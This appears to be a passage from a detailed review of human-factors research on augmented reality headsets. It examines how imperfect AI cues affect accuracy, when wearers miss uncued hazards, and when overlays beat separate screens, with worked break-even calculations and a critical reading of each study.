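For the arrow in the scripted experiment, *c* is 0.89, *w* is 0.13 and *u* is 0.65, so the break-even reliability is 0.52/0.76, or about 68%. Below that, students would have done better with no arrow. The icon breaks even at 0.22/0.37, or about 59%, because a wrong icon harms performance less than a wrong arrow. The arrow is better than the icon when 0.13 + 0.76*r* exceeds 0.43 + 0.37*r*, which happens above about 77%. At the 83% reliability used in the experiment, the arrow was better by only about two percentage points,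 although students were also about 15 seconds faster with it.

The live-model experiment has a much higher break-even point. People working alone were already right 89.6% of the time, so a cue could improve accuracy only a little. With *c* at 98%, the figure that fits the overall average, and *w* at 33.1%, the arrow had to be correct about 87% of the time to break even. The model was correct 88.9% of the time, only slightly above that, which explains why its accuracy benefit was too small to detect.

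The better people are without help, the more reliable the cue has to be. If an experienced mechanic finds the right valve 95% of the time without help and responds to cues as the participants did, the arrow would have to be right about 95% of the time just to avoid making the mechanic less accurate. The mechanic might be better than a student at spotting a wrong valve, which would raise *w* and lower the threshold. Warden and colleagues point out that their students had to compare each object with a picture they had just seen, while an airport security screener, for example, has long known what a weapon looks like. We don't know how much that familiarity protects people from a wrong cue in a headset.

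### When some errors cost more

The calculation above treats all errors as equal, but an error caused by a wrong cue may be worse than an ordinary slip. A mechanic who is unsure of a valve may ask a colleague or test it before use, but may fit it at once if the headset has circled it in green. A model can also repeat a mistake across a workforce, leading twenty mechanics to fit the same wrong part.

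Suppose that an error on a wrong-cue trial costs *k* times as much as any other error. The expected cost of a search with the cue is then

*r*(1 − *c*) + *k*(1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

and the cost of a search without one is 1 − *u*. The table gives the reliability at which each option overtakes the other, using the figures from the scripted experiment.

| Cost of a wrong-cue error, *k* | Icon beats no cue above | Arrow beats no cue above | Arrow beats icon above |
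|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 68% | 77% |
| 2 | 84% | 85% | 87% |
| 5 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 10 | 97% | 97% | 97% |

If wrong-cue errors have a weight of two, the experiment's 83% reliable cues already fall below break-even. At a weight of ten, the arrow has to be right about 97% of the time. The range of reliability in which the icon is the best of the three options shrinks from 59–77% to 84–87% as wrong-cue errors are weighted more heavily, and it disappears at a weight of five. At weights of five or more, the wearer is better off with no cue until the system is reliable enough for the arrow.

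These thresholds don't account for time. An arrow that saves ten seconds on each search may be worth a slightly higher error rate in a warehouse, where a wrong item means a return, but it would not be for a mechanic working on an aircraft's fuel line.

### Why the thresholds are only estimates

All of these thresholds assume that *c* and *w* stay the same as reliability changes, so that people treat a cue that is right 60% of the time exactly as they treat one that is right 99% of the time. Earlier research on automation, which Warden and colleagues review, suggests that people rely less on an aid as it becomes less reliable, and that they are more likely to miss a rare failure in an aid that almost always works. Researchers call the second pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

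If people distrust a poor cue, the formula probably underestimates their accuracy with it. At a reliability of 60%, it gives an accuracy of 59%. If frequent errors led wearers to check, *w* might rise to 30%, and *c* might fall to 85% because they would also reject some correct cues. Average accuracy would then be 63%, almost the same as with no cue. But searches would take longer, because wearers would be doing the checking that the arrow lets them skip.

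When a cue is highly reliable, average accuracy barely changes if wearers start accepting more of its errors, so an employer who looked only at the average would not notice. Suppose an arrow is right 98% of the time and the share of its errors that wearers accept rises from 87% to 95%. Their overall accuracy falls by less than a fifth of a percentage point, but in a thousand searches they accept 19 of the 20 wrong arrows, up from about 17.

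Neither experiment can show how *w* varies. Warden and colleagues tested cues that were 83% and 100% reliable, but only the 83% cue produced wrong-cue trials to measure. Raikwar and colleagues also had only one wrong-cue group. Warden and colleagues call for experiments at several levels of reliability. These would also need to be long, because seeing two wrong arrows in twelve trials, as a student might, is very different from seeing one in a month at work.

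### Wrong advice in other tasks

More recent studies have looked at wrong AI advice in tasks other than finding a block. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025), 32 people wearing an Apple Vision Pro, a video pass-through headset, had 20 seconds to choose one of four coffee machines in a two-floor building. The best machine was the one that would supply a cup soonest, counting one second for each metre of walking and 15 seconds for each person in the queue.

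In half the trials, participants saw the machines and queues on a flat minimap. In the other half, an X-ray view showed the machines and the waiting people at full size, in their true positions behind the walls. Participants used each view with and without AI suggestions. The AI was scripted to recommend the best machine in five of every eight trials, a middling one in two and the worst in one. Its accuracy was 75%, counting a middling recommendation as half right. The researchers told participants that the suggestions could be wrong but not how often, and gave no feedback on their choices.

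The median score with the minimap was 0.88, whether or not participants had the AI. With the X-ray view, it was 0.70 with the AI and 0.66 without. Liu and colleagues had expected the X-ray view to help people judge the AI's suggestions, because they would not have to match a map to the building. Instead, they found more misplaced reliance with the X-ray view, mostly people accepting poor suggestions. In interviews, participants said they had trouble judging depth and distance through walls. The researchers also think the view's realism made the suggestions more convincing.

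The scores suggest a simpler explanation for part of this, which is that participants relied on the AI more when their own judgement was worse. With the X-ray view, a participant who always obeyed the AI would have scored 0.75, better than the typical score without the AI, so relying on it was reasonable. With the minimap, always obeying would have lowered the typical score from 0.88 to 0.75, and participants avoided that drop. But participants with the X-ray view couldn't tell the AI's good suggestions from its bad ones, so they scored lower than the AI alone.

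The minimap result is also the clearest headset case of wrong advice doing little harm. The AI recommended something other than the best machine in three of eight trials, and the typical score did not fall. The minimap showed the queues and the layout on a single plan, so participants could check a suggestion with a little arithmetic, whereas the students with toy blocks had to check the arrow against their memory. But the AI did not improve the minimap scores either, so a company would have little reason to pay for it.

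People do not always stop using a cue when they recognise that it is poor, so an option to switch it off is weak protection. In *Scene Awareness While Using Multiple Navigation Aids in AR Search* (2025), participants searched a large area with arrows and other navigation aids that they could hide. Many kept all the aids visible, even when they could plainly see that the arrows were unstable and inaccurate and found them distracting. The researchers describe this as a general tendency to rely on every aid available.

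People using a phone app outdoors were more sceptical. *NavSight in the Wild* (2026) studied people with low vision whose phones highlighted objects, such as pavements and fences, in the camera image. Every participant noticed recognition errors by comparing the highlights with what they could see. One distrusted scattered patches because a pavement should form a straight or curved line. Another found that the highlights were accurate when she held the phone still but flickered when she walked. Five formed theories about why the errors happened and changed how they used the app, although the theories were not always well founded. Two believed that the app would be more accurate if they asked it to look for fewer kinds of object.

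Inconsistent errors reduced participants' trust the most. The app marked some stair handrails as fences but not others, and it highlighted things that nobody had asked for while missing things that they had selected. These mistakes are much easier to notice than a steady arrow wrongly pointing at a similar block, and participants met them repeatedly on real walks. Everyone noticed some errors, but this doesn't show that anyone noticed them all. A person can know that an app often marks handrails as fences and still trust it the one time it fails to mark a step.

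## What do wearers fail to notice while they follow cues?

People wearing headsets often miss important things that no cue has marked. In experiments, students overlooked nearly half of the explosive devices pictured in a scene on a desktop screen and almost two thirds of those shown in a headset. It is much less clear how many of these misses the cues caused, because students without a cue did nearly as badly.

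### Pilots and the blocked runway

Research on this problem began in aviation. A head-up display is a transparent screen in front of the pilot that shows flight information over the view through the windscreen. The pilot can read it without looking down or refocusing, so, like a headset, it reduces the effort of accessing information.

In *Cognitive issues in head-up displays*, Fischer, Haines and Price (1980) tested eight airline pilots in a Boeing 727 simulator. The pilots made 18 landing approaches with a head-up display and 13 with conventional instruments, in poor visibility, turbulence and shifting winds. They kept closer to the correct path with the display. But when another aircraft unexpectedly moved onto the runway, they took 4.13 seconds on average to respond with the display and 1.75 seconds without it. Two of the eight never saw the aircraft when using the display.

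A jet landing at about 70 metres a second travels some 170 metres in the extra 2.4 seconds. The true effect was probably larger, because the average excludes any pilot who never saw an obstacle and so had no response time.

The pilots are unlikely to have been looking in the wrong direction, since the display put its symbols in the same part of the view as the runway. A related report, *Head-up transition behavior of pilots with and without head-up display*, suggests another explanation. It describes eight Boeing 727 pilots who each flew 31 simulated approaches, the same total as in the obstacle experiment, so it probably covers the same flights. All but one of them kept flying by the display after descending below the cloud. Pilots with conventional instruments have to look up from them before landing, and so take a fresh look at the runway, but pilots with a head-up display don't have to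 make that switch.

Eight pilots are too few to estimate the delay reliably, but later research found similar problems. In *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) cite work in which pilots with head-mounted AR displays followed their flight path more closely but missed more critical events. They also cite a study in which drivers with an AR head-up display were less likely to see pedestrians crossing the road.

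### The target without a cue

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999), in *Target cuing in visual search*, studied cues that show people where to look, whereas the displays in the runway experiment gave pilots flight guidance. In two experiments, people searched for targets hidden in simulated terrain while also monitoring information on the display. A helmet-mounted display cued the targets they expected to find. Some scenes also contained a nuclear weapon, a rarer and more important target that the display never cued. The cues helped people find the expected targets but drew their attention away from the weapon.

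Warden's dissertation describes a 2001 follow-up by Yeh and Wickens in which cues that were sometimes wrong caused less of this tunnelling than perfect cues. People who trusted the cue less may have spread their attention more widely. If so, a mechanic whose arrow is nearly always right may be the most likely to overlook the pressure gauge.

Warden looked for the same tunnelling in the desktop and HoloLens 2 experiments that compared single and paired cues, and in a third experiment in virtual reality, where students moved along an outdoor path at walking speed. In all three, students searched for a routine target such as a rock or a log, and cues marked only these targets. In one trial in six, the scene also contained an explosive device such as a landmine. Students had studied pictures of the devices beforehand, and under the instructions, a device took precedence over the routine target.

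On the desktop, students missed 47.7% of the devices when a cue marked the routine target and 43.5% without a cue, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the HoloLens 2, they missed 64.5% of the devices overall, compared with about 11% of the routine targets, and cueing again made no reliable difference. In virtual reality, cueing raised the share of missed devices by an estimated 7 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 3-point decrease to a 17-point increase.

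Pooling all three experiments, which included 119 people, gives an estimate that cues made people miss about 4.5 more devices in every hundred, with an interval from 1 fewer to 10 more. Warden treats this as weak evidence of tunnelling. The result is compatible with no effect, but also with ten more missed devices in every hundred, which would matter a great deal to someone clearing a road.

The experiments could not settle the question because each student had only two trials with an uncued device, one in the block with perfect cues and one in the block with unreliable cues. On the desktop, students missed the device in 40 of the 92 uncued trials. Warden also combined the two blocks in this analysis, so we can't tell whether unreliable cues reduced tunnelling as they had in 2001.

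The gaze line came closer to showing a harmful effect. On the desktop, students missed about 11 percentage points more devices when a gaze line led to the routine target than when they had no cue (p = 0.067). The gaze line was also the fastest single cue in the desktop and headset experiments, so the cue that guides attention best may also be the one that most keeps people from noticing other things. But Warden tested several cues, and one borderline result among them is not strong evidence.

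Students did not find the devices more slowly when a cue marked something else. On the desktop, they took an average of 2.2 seconds to find a target of either kind when the routine one was cued and 2.9 seconds when it was not. They were also faster with the cue in virtual reality, but there was no reliable difference in the HoloLens 2. These times include only the devices that students found. Warden suggests that students may have looked quickly for a device first, as the instructions encouraged, and missed more of them by rushing.

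Under the serial search model, if nobody looked for the device deliberately, a student without a cue who inspected objects one by one until finding the routine target would come across the device about half the time. With complete tunnelling, a cued student would look only at the cued object and almost never see the device. The cued students on the desktop found more than half of the devices, so they must have looked beyond the cued object. The layout helped them, because the device always lay within 17.5 centimetres of the routine target on a screen more than a metre wide.

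In the headset experiment the device could be much farther away, up to about 60% of the width of the scene. The HoloLens 2 also drew the whole scene, so anything outside its small display was invisible until the student turned towards it. A real landmine beside a road would not disappear outside the display, so the 64.5% miss rate may overstate how often people miss objects when searching real places.

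Yeh and colleagues may have found a clearer drop in what wearers noticed because their participants, unlike Warden's students, also had to monitor the display, which left less attention for the terrain. A mechanic who reads repair instructions in the headset while following an arrow is more like Yeh's participants.

### What people remember of the place

People can also follow cues successfully but have a poor idea afterwards of where they have been. In *The Impact of Navigation Aids on Search Performance and Object Recall*, 24 volunteers aged 18 to 31 wore a HoloLens 2 on a university concourse of 1,456 square metres, where the researchers had placed real and virtual objects such as lounge chairs, shade tents and beach umbrellas. In each trial, volunteers had up to ten minutes to find 24 virtual gems and walk up to each one to classify it.

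Each person did this four times, once without help and once with each of three aids. One aid was a set of two-metre arrows in the air above the gems. Another was a radar, a round map in the display that turned with the wearer. The third was a compass, a strip across the display that showed the direction of every gem and the distance to those in front. Without an aid, 14 of the 24 people failed to find all the gems in time, compared with three using the radar, two using the arrows and one using the compass.

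Everyone preferred the arrows to the radar, and people found the first six gems fastest with them. The advantage disappeared for the last six, partly because columns and building corners hid some of the arrows. The radar and compass showed every remaining gem wherever it was.

The aids had two measurable drawbacks during the search. People also had to listen to a stream of spoken words and respond to one of them, and they responded more slowly with the compass than with no aid. The headset's eye tracker showed that people spent less time looking outside the display area when they had the compass or the radar. The aids appeared in the display area, which covers only a small part of what someone walking across a concourse needs to watch.

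After the last trial, the volunteers classified each object on a list as absent, real, virtual, or present in both forms. They were much less accurate with real objects than with virtual ones (Cohen's *d* = 1.79, where 0.8 is usually called large). The difference was smaller in an earlier experiment without navigation aids (*d* = 1.37), and the researchers take the increase as a sign that the aids drew people's attention further from their physical surroundings.

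That inference is weak. The volunteers took the memory test once, after they had searched with each aid and without any, so the results do not show which objects they would have remembered after searching without help. The earlier experiment used for comparison tested different people on somewhat different tasks. The gap between real and virtual objects is large enough to take seriously, but the experiment does not show that the arrows, the radar or the compass caused it.

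### When the targets are real too

Some of the same researchers then ran an indoor study with different results. In *On the Go with AR* (Kim, Bullock and colleagues, 2025), 24 adults wearing a HoloLens 2 walked eight times through an L-shaped area of about 209 square metres. On each walk they searched, without cues, for six virtual gems and six physical ones, which were small coloured lamps that the virtual gems closely imitated.

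People found the physical gems more often than the virtual ones and classified them more accurately. In a surprise memory test at the end, they recalled three real objects (an ice box, a camping chair and a beach umbrella) about as well as three virtual ones (a coconut, a hammock and a grill).

Kim and colleagues think the main reason for the difference from the outdoor result is what people were looking for. When every target is virtual, people need to attend to the real world only to avoid walking into things, but when half the targets are real lamps, they have a reason to examine the real furniture. This fits other research suggesting that people tend to notice what resembles the thing they are attending to. In experiments described by Hults and colleagues, people who tracked black shapes and ignored white ones were more likely to notice an unexpected dark grey shape than a light grey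 one.

By this reasoning, the outdoor result applies poorly to a mechanic following an arrow to a real valve. It applies better to someone who works mainly with displayed content, such as a technician following a virtual diagram beside a machine.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their search area was also smaller, and indoors. The outdoor volunteers also had displayed aids to consult on three of their four searches, while the indoor participants had no aid that located the gems. The memory tests were scored differently too. Outdoors, remembering a real chair but believing it was virtual counted as an error, whereas indoors the researchers scored memory for an object separately from knowing whether it was real. Indoor participants misremembered some real objects as virtual, but never the reverse, so scoring their test like the outdoor one would have made their memory for real objects look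 worse. Some of the outdoor gap may come from the same confusion, in which case the volunteers noticed more of the real objects than their scores suggest.

The indoor result also does not show that people remember real and virtual objects equally well, because a test with 24 people and three objects of each kind could have missed a moderate difference. Wearers may have detected physical gems at a higher rate because they can see a lamp from the corner of an eye but can see a virtual gem only inside the display.

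### A monster in the corridor

Kim and colleagues also placed a virtual Godzilla, 190 centimetres tall, in a passage leading off the route. It stood in the same place on all eight walks, just behind a stool that sometimes held a gem. After each walk, the researchers asked people whether they had seen anything noteworthy. Eight of the 24 participants never noticed it during the session.

On half of the walks, people had to stay inside a green ring that moved along the route at 0.92 metres per second, 75 centimetres above the floor. Of the 16 people who noticed Godzilla, 15 first did so on a walk without the ring. If the ring had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 2,000 experiments. The paper's test statistic, 61.25, is larger than such a comparison of 24 people can produce, but the conclusion holds. People were also more likely to notice the monster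 when the corridor was lightly decorated than when virtual images covered about two thirds of its walls.

The ring did not reduce the number of gems people found, so an employer who measured only the completed work would have seen no harm. But people felt less successful when they followed the ring. They also walked shorter distances and turned their heads less. Those who turned their heads more were more likely to notice Godzilla.

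This is the clearest evidence that following displayed guidance can make people notice less as they walk. But the guidance was unusual because the ring gave participants a position and a pace to keep, which made it a second task. Amazon's glasses give delivery drivers less demanding walking directions, and an arrow pointing to a valve does not control where someone walks.

The experiment may exaggerate how easily people miss a real hazard, because a virtual Godzilla is an imperfect stand-in for one. The HoloLens 2 display is so narrow that someone walking in the ring and facing forwards may have passed the side passage without the headset ever drawing the monster. A real forklift truck in the same passage would be visible from the corner of an eye, and it would probably be moving and making a noise. In a corridor full of virtual decorations, people may also have taken the monster for another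 decoration.

On the other hand, a monster as tall as a person is far more striking than a trailing cable or a patch of oil, and people had eight chances to notice it. Some of the objects they were searching for were also virtual, which should have made them readier to notice a virtual monster. A worker attending to displayed content might be less ready to notice a real hazard. A better test would use a real object that is safe but out of place.

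### When is a miss inattentional blindness?

Someone who looks for two things at once and finds only one has divided their attention badly. Someone who overlooks a visible object that they had no reason to expect shows inattentional blindness. From the outside, the two misses look the same. Hults and colleagues set three conditions that a study must meet to demonstrate inattentional blindness:

- The object must be entirely unexpected. Once people have noticed one surprise, or a researcher has asked them about one, they are on the lookout for others, so only the first counts.
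- People must be able to do their main task without noticing the object.
- The researchers must measure noticing directly, by asking people whether they saw the object or by recording an action that shows they did.

Eye tracking alone does not meet the last condition. Hults and colleagues cite an experiment in which 20 of 24 radiologists searching chest scans for lung nodules missed an inserted picture of a gorilla, although more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. Hults and colleagues found that many of the medical studies they reviewed, including several on AR in surgery, did not fully meet the conditions.

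Warden's experiments test divided attention, since students knew about the devices and were told to find them. So does the work by Yeh and colleagues, where the uncued targets were less expected than the others but still part of the search. This doesn't make the misses less serious. Hults and colleagues note that people often miss rare targets even when they know such targets may appear, which helps explain why students missed so many devices without any cue.

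The outdoor study can't show what wearers failed to notice, because a memory test given after four searches can't separate objects they never noticed from ones they noticed and forgot. The runway experiment comes closer, because it used an unexpected obstacle and a response that showed whether the pilot had seen it. But pilots check that the runway is clear as part of landing, so the obstacle was relevant to their task. Any pilot who met the obstacle both with and without the display would also have been less surprised the second time.

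Godzilla meets the conditions best, but only on the first walk. After that, the researchers' question about noteworthy things gave people a reason to look for them. Kim and colleagues report the kind of walk on which people first noticed the monster, but not how many noticed it on their first walk. Inattentional blindness also applies only to things that people could have seen, which excludes the monster whenever it was outside the display.

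The type of miss affects what an employer can do about it. Tests of working memory and attention predict how well people divide their attention, and practice can help with rare events of a known kind. So an employer could train mechanics to glance at the pressure gauge at set moments. But a review of 38 articles cited by Hults and colleagues found little relation between these abilities and noticing truly unexpected objects. Choosing attentive staff may therefore do little to protect a colleague who puts a hand where nobody expects it. For such cases, Hults and colleagues suggest adding a second person with a different task or different expectations, who would be more likely to see what the first one misses.

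## Is the same advice better on a headset or on a separate screen?

Advice tends to work better on a headset when the worker has to combine it with something in the scene and the display shows little else. It tends to work better on a tablet, phone or monitor when the worker must concentrate on one source at a time or has a lot to read.

Simple arithmetic captures the trade-off for speed. Suppose a task takes *k* shifts of gaze between the advice and the scene, each costing *s* seconds when the two are apart. An overlay removes most of these shifts but slows the worker by *c* seconds through clutter. The overlay is quicker when

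*ks* > *c*

Moving the screen farther away raises *s*, and adding detail to the overlay raises *c*. The task sets *k*, the number of gaze shifts. A mechanic who reads a safety notice before starting shifts gaze once, while one who checks a wiring diagram against a bundle of cables may do so forty times. Psychologists call reading the notice a focused-attention task and checking the diagram an integration task. Under their proximity compatibility principle, sources of information should be close together if people must combine them and apart if people must read them separately.

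### How much does looking away cost?

*Information Access Effort* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2022) divides the distance between two sources of information into zones. Within about 3 degrees, people can take in both without moving their eyes. Up to 20 or 25 degrees they need only an eye movement, and beyond that they have to turn the head and eventually the body. Effort should therefore rise slowly at first and then steeply. In the toy-block experiment, lowering the cue by 12.6 degrees made no difference, perhaps because people could still see it by moving only their eyes.

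To test the curve, the researchers had 26 students sit facing a wall while wearing HoloLens 2 headsets. In one task, a two-digit number appeared 2, 16, 32 or 50 degrees to the right of a cross, and students pressed a key to show whether it was above or below 45. In the other, they judged whether the difference between a number at the left edge and a second number, at one of the same four distances, was above or below 37.

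Response times and errors did not follow the expected curve, and neither changed reliably over the whole range. Errors rose between 2 and 16 degrees (p = 0.048), where students rarely turned their heads and probably relied on a hasty eye movement. From 32 degrees they turned their heads, and accuracy recovered with no increase in response time. Warden and colleagues suggest that people avoid head movements because of the physical effort rather than the delay.

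The experiment made looking away unusually easy. Each block of trials used a single distance, so students could learn where the next number would appear. They also saw the first number for three seconds before the second appeared, so they could memorise the first and shift their gaze only once.

In *Information Access Costs With an Augmented Reality Head-Mounted Display*, Poole, Warden and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to map reading. People judged whether a pair of coordinates fell inside a red zone on a map shown at various distances from the coordinates. Response times rose with distance, considerably more than in earlier work on a wide monitor, and head movements added more time from about 32 degrees. Accuracy did not change. Placing coordinates on a map probably takes several looks back and forth, so a delay too small to detect in a single look would add up.

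People can lose less time to a separate screen by looking at it less often. *Shifting reliance between the internal and external world*, a meta-analysis of data from 28 experiments, found that people hold more in memory when looking something up takes more effort. So a mechanic whose tablet lies at the far end of the bench may memorise a part number and not check it again. The mechanic would lose little time but would depend on a memory that may be wrong.

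### Which tasks favour an overlay?

Aviation researchers compared the two arrangements long before headsets reached the workplace. Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, pooled all the studies they could find that showed the same information on a head-up display and on a display lower down. The head-up display did better on most tasks, but worse for keeping to the flight path while cruising and for noticing events on the final approach to landing. It was worse for noticing events only when they were entirely unexpected, like the aircraft on the runway in the 1980 simulator study.

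Fadden and colleagues also found an advantage for conformal images, which line up with the things they represent, such as a drawn horizon that lies on the real one. An arrow or circle on a headset works in the same way. According to Warden and colleagues, the same analysis showed a larger benefit from head-up displays when people had to combine information from the display and the outside world, for example by following a symbol to an object on the runway.

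The more recent meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Cost and Benefits of Overlay versus Separate Displays* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), separated results by type of task. On integration tasks, people responded faster with an overlay and were no less accurate. On focused-attention tasks, they were more accurate with separate displays. The 82 effect sizes in the analysis came from only 17 studies, so they provide less evidence than 82 separate studies would.

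Because the overlay saved time and the separate display prevented errors, a company that timed its workers but did not check their work could see only the headset's benefit. Many jobs also mix tasks that require integrating the advice with the scene and tasks that don't. A mechanic has to connect a circle with the valve it marks but can read a table of tightening torques on its own, and so might do better with the circle in the headset and the table on a tablet.

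### How much does clutter cost?

A busy scene can make displayed text hard to read, and displayed symbols can make objects in the scene hard to find. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) note in *Effects of Color Commonality of Overlay Clutter and Information Access Effort* that both the colour and the amount of overlaid material can stop people from focusing on one layer.

The same research group first measured the drawbacks of overlays on ordinary monitors, including in the map experiments in Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2024), *Quantitative effects of overlay clutter and information access effort*. In the desktop work, an overlay added a delay of about half a second and led to more errors on questions about a single layer. A monitor shows both layers at the same depth, but a headset sends a slightly different image to each eye, which can make the overlay appear to float in front of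 the scene and so be easier to separate from it.

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter costs in head-mounted displays*, tested this with a HoloLens 2 and analysed data from 49 students. A one-metre-square landscape photograph appeared about 2.4 metres away, with a map either 32 centimetres in front of it or beside it. Some questions concerned only the landscape, such as whether it contained an enemy tank, and others only the map, such as which of two mountains was higher. Students never had to combine the two, so the experiment did not test the overlay's main advantage.

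Students took 7.90 seconds per question with the overlay and 7.45 with the images side by side (p = 0.014). Overall error rates were the same, but when the map lay over the landscape, students made more errors on the landscape task (Cohen's *d* = 0.50) and fewer on the map task (*d* = 0.38). Warden and colleagues attribute this to a biological tendency to prioritize nearer things.

The layout may also explain the map result. Side by side, the two images spanned 45.2 degrees, slightly more than the 43 degrees of the HoloLens 2 display, so students facing the middle could not see the outer edges of both images at once. The overlaid map was straight ahead and entirely in view, which may have made it easier to read.

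The paper's discussion also states that the headset eliminated any loss of speed or accuracy from overlay clutter. The overlay did cause fewer errors on the headset than in the desktop experiment, but the paper's results contradict the claim about speed, because the 0.45-second delay is almost the same as the half-second delay on a monitor.

We can use 0.45 seconds as a rough value for *c*, since students had no need to look back and forth. If each shift of gaze to a separate screen takes 0.3 seconds, the overlay is faster from the second shift onwards. An integration task easily requires that many. But *c* is an average over maps with about 4, 15 or 22 symbols, and students became slower and made more errors as clutter increased. With a cluttered map, a worker would need to make more shifts before the overlay was faster.

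The experiment gives weaker support to the claim that map clutter hurts the search of a scene more than it hurts map reading. For the landscape questions, cluttered maps always came with cluttered landscapes and simple maps with simple ones, so students may have slowed down because the landscape itself was harder to search. The difference between the two tasks was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers analysed times in seconds instead of their logarithms. The headset drew both the landscape and the map, so students did not have to look through the display at a real scene.

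### Imperfect cues on a headset and a handheld display

Target cues should work better on a headset, because a soldier has to match the cue to a place in the terrain. Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003), in *Head Up versus Head Down*, asked people to find and identify hidden targets while monitoring information on a helmet-mounted or handheld display. They also varied how precisely the cue showed the target's position.

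In the first experiment, the display showed little besides the cue. People detected cued targets better with the helmet display than with the handheld one, whether the cue was precise or imprecise, but the helmet display didn't help with uncued targets. In the second experiment, the display was full of information. When the helmet display included material irrelevant to the task, people detected targets less well than with the handheld display, and the disadvantage grew with the amount of data they had to inspect. The cue and headset were the same in both experiments, so the added information turned the headset's advantage into a disadvantage.

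*Head-Up vs. Head-Down*, a conference paper by the same four researchers (Yeh, Wickens and colleagues, 2001), probably reports an early analysis of these experiments. It found that detection fell only slightly when the cue was imprecise by more than 7.5 degrees. Less precise cues also had a benefit, since people trusted them less and spread their attention more widely after the system unexpectedly failed. A cue that shows a region may therefore serve the wearer better than one that marks an exact point when the software can't locate the target that precisely.

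In the most quoted study of this kind, soldiers received cues that were 85% reliable. According to Warden and colleagues, the soldiers did better with an arrow in the headset than with a handheld display when the cue was correct, but worse when it marked something that was not a target.

The source of that result is uncertain. Warden and colleagues credit it to Yeh and Wickens's *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), in which 16 military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets. But that experiment compared 100% and 75% reliable cues and two levels of image realism, not a headset and a handheld display. Warden and colleagues' description is closer to the 2003 study, which did compare the two displays.

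The pattern is still plausible. Someone who sees a cue on a handheld screen has to look up and find the place in the terrain, which gives them a chance to notice that nothing is there. An arrow in the headset removes that step, which makes it faster to use but more dangerous when it is wrong. The toy-block experiment, in which the more direct cue also misled people more, had no handheld display, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

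### Headsets, phones and monitors at work

The best workplace comparison comes from aircraft maintenance. *Augmented Reality at Work* (Zhu, Yi and Li, 2025) reports a field experiment in which technicians received job information through AR glasses or a mobile phone. According to a summary from Yi's university, Tsinghua SEM (2025), the experiment lasted three months at a large Chinese airline and covered the short inspections between flights, where the two devices replaced paper job cards. The researchers filmed the work from the technicians' viewpoint and from outside, and combined the recordings with questionnaires.

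Technicians using the glasses stayed more focused on the job and performed better. The advantage was greatest for information about the specific part in front of them and shrank as the information became more complex. Technicians who were more tired gained more from the glasses, and the extra focus lasted into later steps for which they received no information. These findings, from professionals doing real inspections, match the laboratory pattern. The Tsinghua summary recommends glasses for essential information and a phone or tablet for complex material.

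In *New workers or new tasks* (2026), 34 professional naval maintenance workers completed 3,128 small tasks in a realistic laboratory, using AR guidance for some and instructions on a desktop computer for others. They finished faster with AR guidance, especially if they were inexperienced or had just switched to a different type of task. Inexperienced workers also found the tasks easier with it, while experienced workers noticed no difference. The study recommends a longer introduction with written instructions for people who will later have to work without the headset.

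Studies that compare a headset with other equipment often change the advice as well as where it appears. AR guidance can mark a component directly, while written instructions have to describe it. *A Comparison of Soldier Performance Using Current Land Navigation Equipment* (Glumm, Marshak and colleagues, 1998), a US Army field study, found that soldiers walked shorter distances between waypoints and reported less mental workload with a helmet display than with their existing equipment. But the helmet display also brought the navigation information together, which may have helped as much as its position in front of the eyes. The results show that the complete AR systems worked better than what they replaced, but not how much of the benefit came from wearing the screen.

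### Focus, convergence and brightness

Headsets also place demands on the eyes that a tablet beside the work does not. To see a real object, each eye adjusts its lens to focus at the object's distance. Optometrists measure focus in dioptres, the reciprocal of the distance in metres, so an object half a metre away requires 2 dioptres. The two eyes must also turn inwards, or converge, to point at the object.

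Most headsets have a single fixed focal distance, about two metres in the HoloLens 2. The software can change how far away an image seems by shifting it in each eye, which changes how much the eyes converge, but they must still focus at that fixed distance. The table gives the focus and convergence required for objects at three distances, assuming eyes 6.3 centimetres apart.

| Distance of the real object | Focus needed | Convergence angle | Difference in focus from an image at 2 m |
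|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.1 dioptres | 0.4° | 0.4 dioptres |
| 2 m | 0.5 dioptres | 1.8° | none |
| 0.5 m | 2.0 dioptres | 7.2° | 1.5 dioptres |

Headset labels are hard to place well at arm's length, where mechanics and surgeons do most of their work. If the software draws a label at two metres, a mechanic has to change both focus and convergence when looking from the label to a valve. If it draws the label at the valve's distance, the mechanic's eyes converge on the valve but have to focus four times as far away to see the label sharply. This is the conflict between convergence and focus. A tablet propped beside the valve avoids both problems because its text is at the same distance as the valve.

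A video pass-through headset shows both the room and the overlay on its screens, so the wearer doesn't refocus between them. But the conflict then applies to real objects too, including the valve.

Mismatched convergence probably explains why people in the experiment by Binetti and colleagues did worse when the arrow was much nearer than the boxes. The headset drew both, so the arrow and boxes probably required the same focus and differed only in convergence. The 2025 clutter experiment could not show much of this effect because its map and landscape were only 32 centimetres apart in apparent depth, and the headset also drew both.

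Refocusing is likely to get harder with age because the lens of the eye stiffens. Many people over about 45 cannot focus at half a metre without reading glasses, so an older mechanic might see the headset's label clearly but the valve as a blur. Most of these experiments used student volunteers, who would seldom have that problem.

Optical see-through headsets have a separate difficulty because they can only add light to the scene. If the background reaches the eye with luminance *B* and the display adds *L*, the contrast between a displayed letter and its background is (*B* + *L*)/*B*. If the display adds 500 candelas per square metre, a letter is 11 times as bright as a workshop wall at 50, but only 1.1 times as bright as sunlit concrete at 5,000, which makes it hard to read. Kim and colleagues note that designers have to surround dark shapes with halos or highlights because the display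 can't draw black. They also list eye fatigue and distorted perception of colour and depth among the effects of these limits.

Making the overlay more opaque improves legibility but hides more of the scene. *Effects of Head Mounted Display Clutter, Transparency, and Optical Distance* (Cardenas, 2026) tested this with 54 people who steered a small speedboat through a virtual sea containing islands, mines and logs. The navigation display varied in opacity, clutter and distance from the eye (2 or 10 metres). People passed closer to hazards when the display was both opaque and cluttered. They also passed closer when the sea was crowded and the display was at 2 metres.

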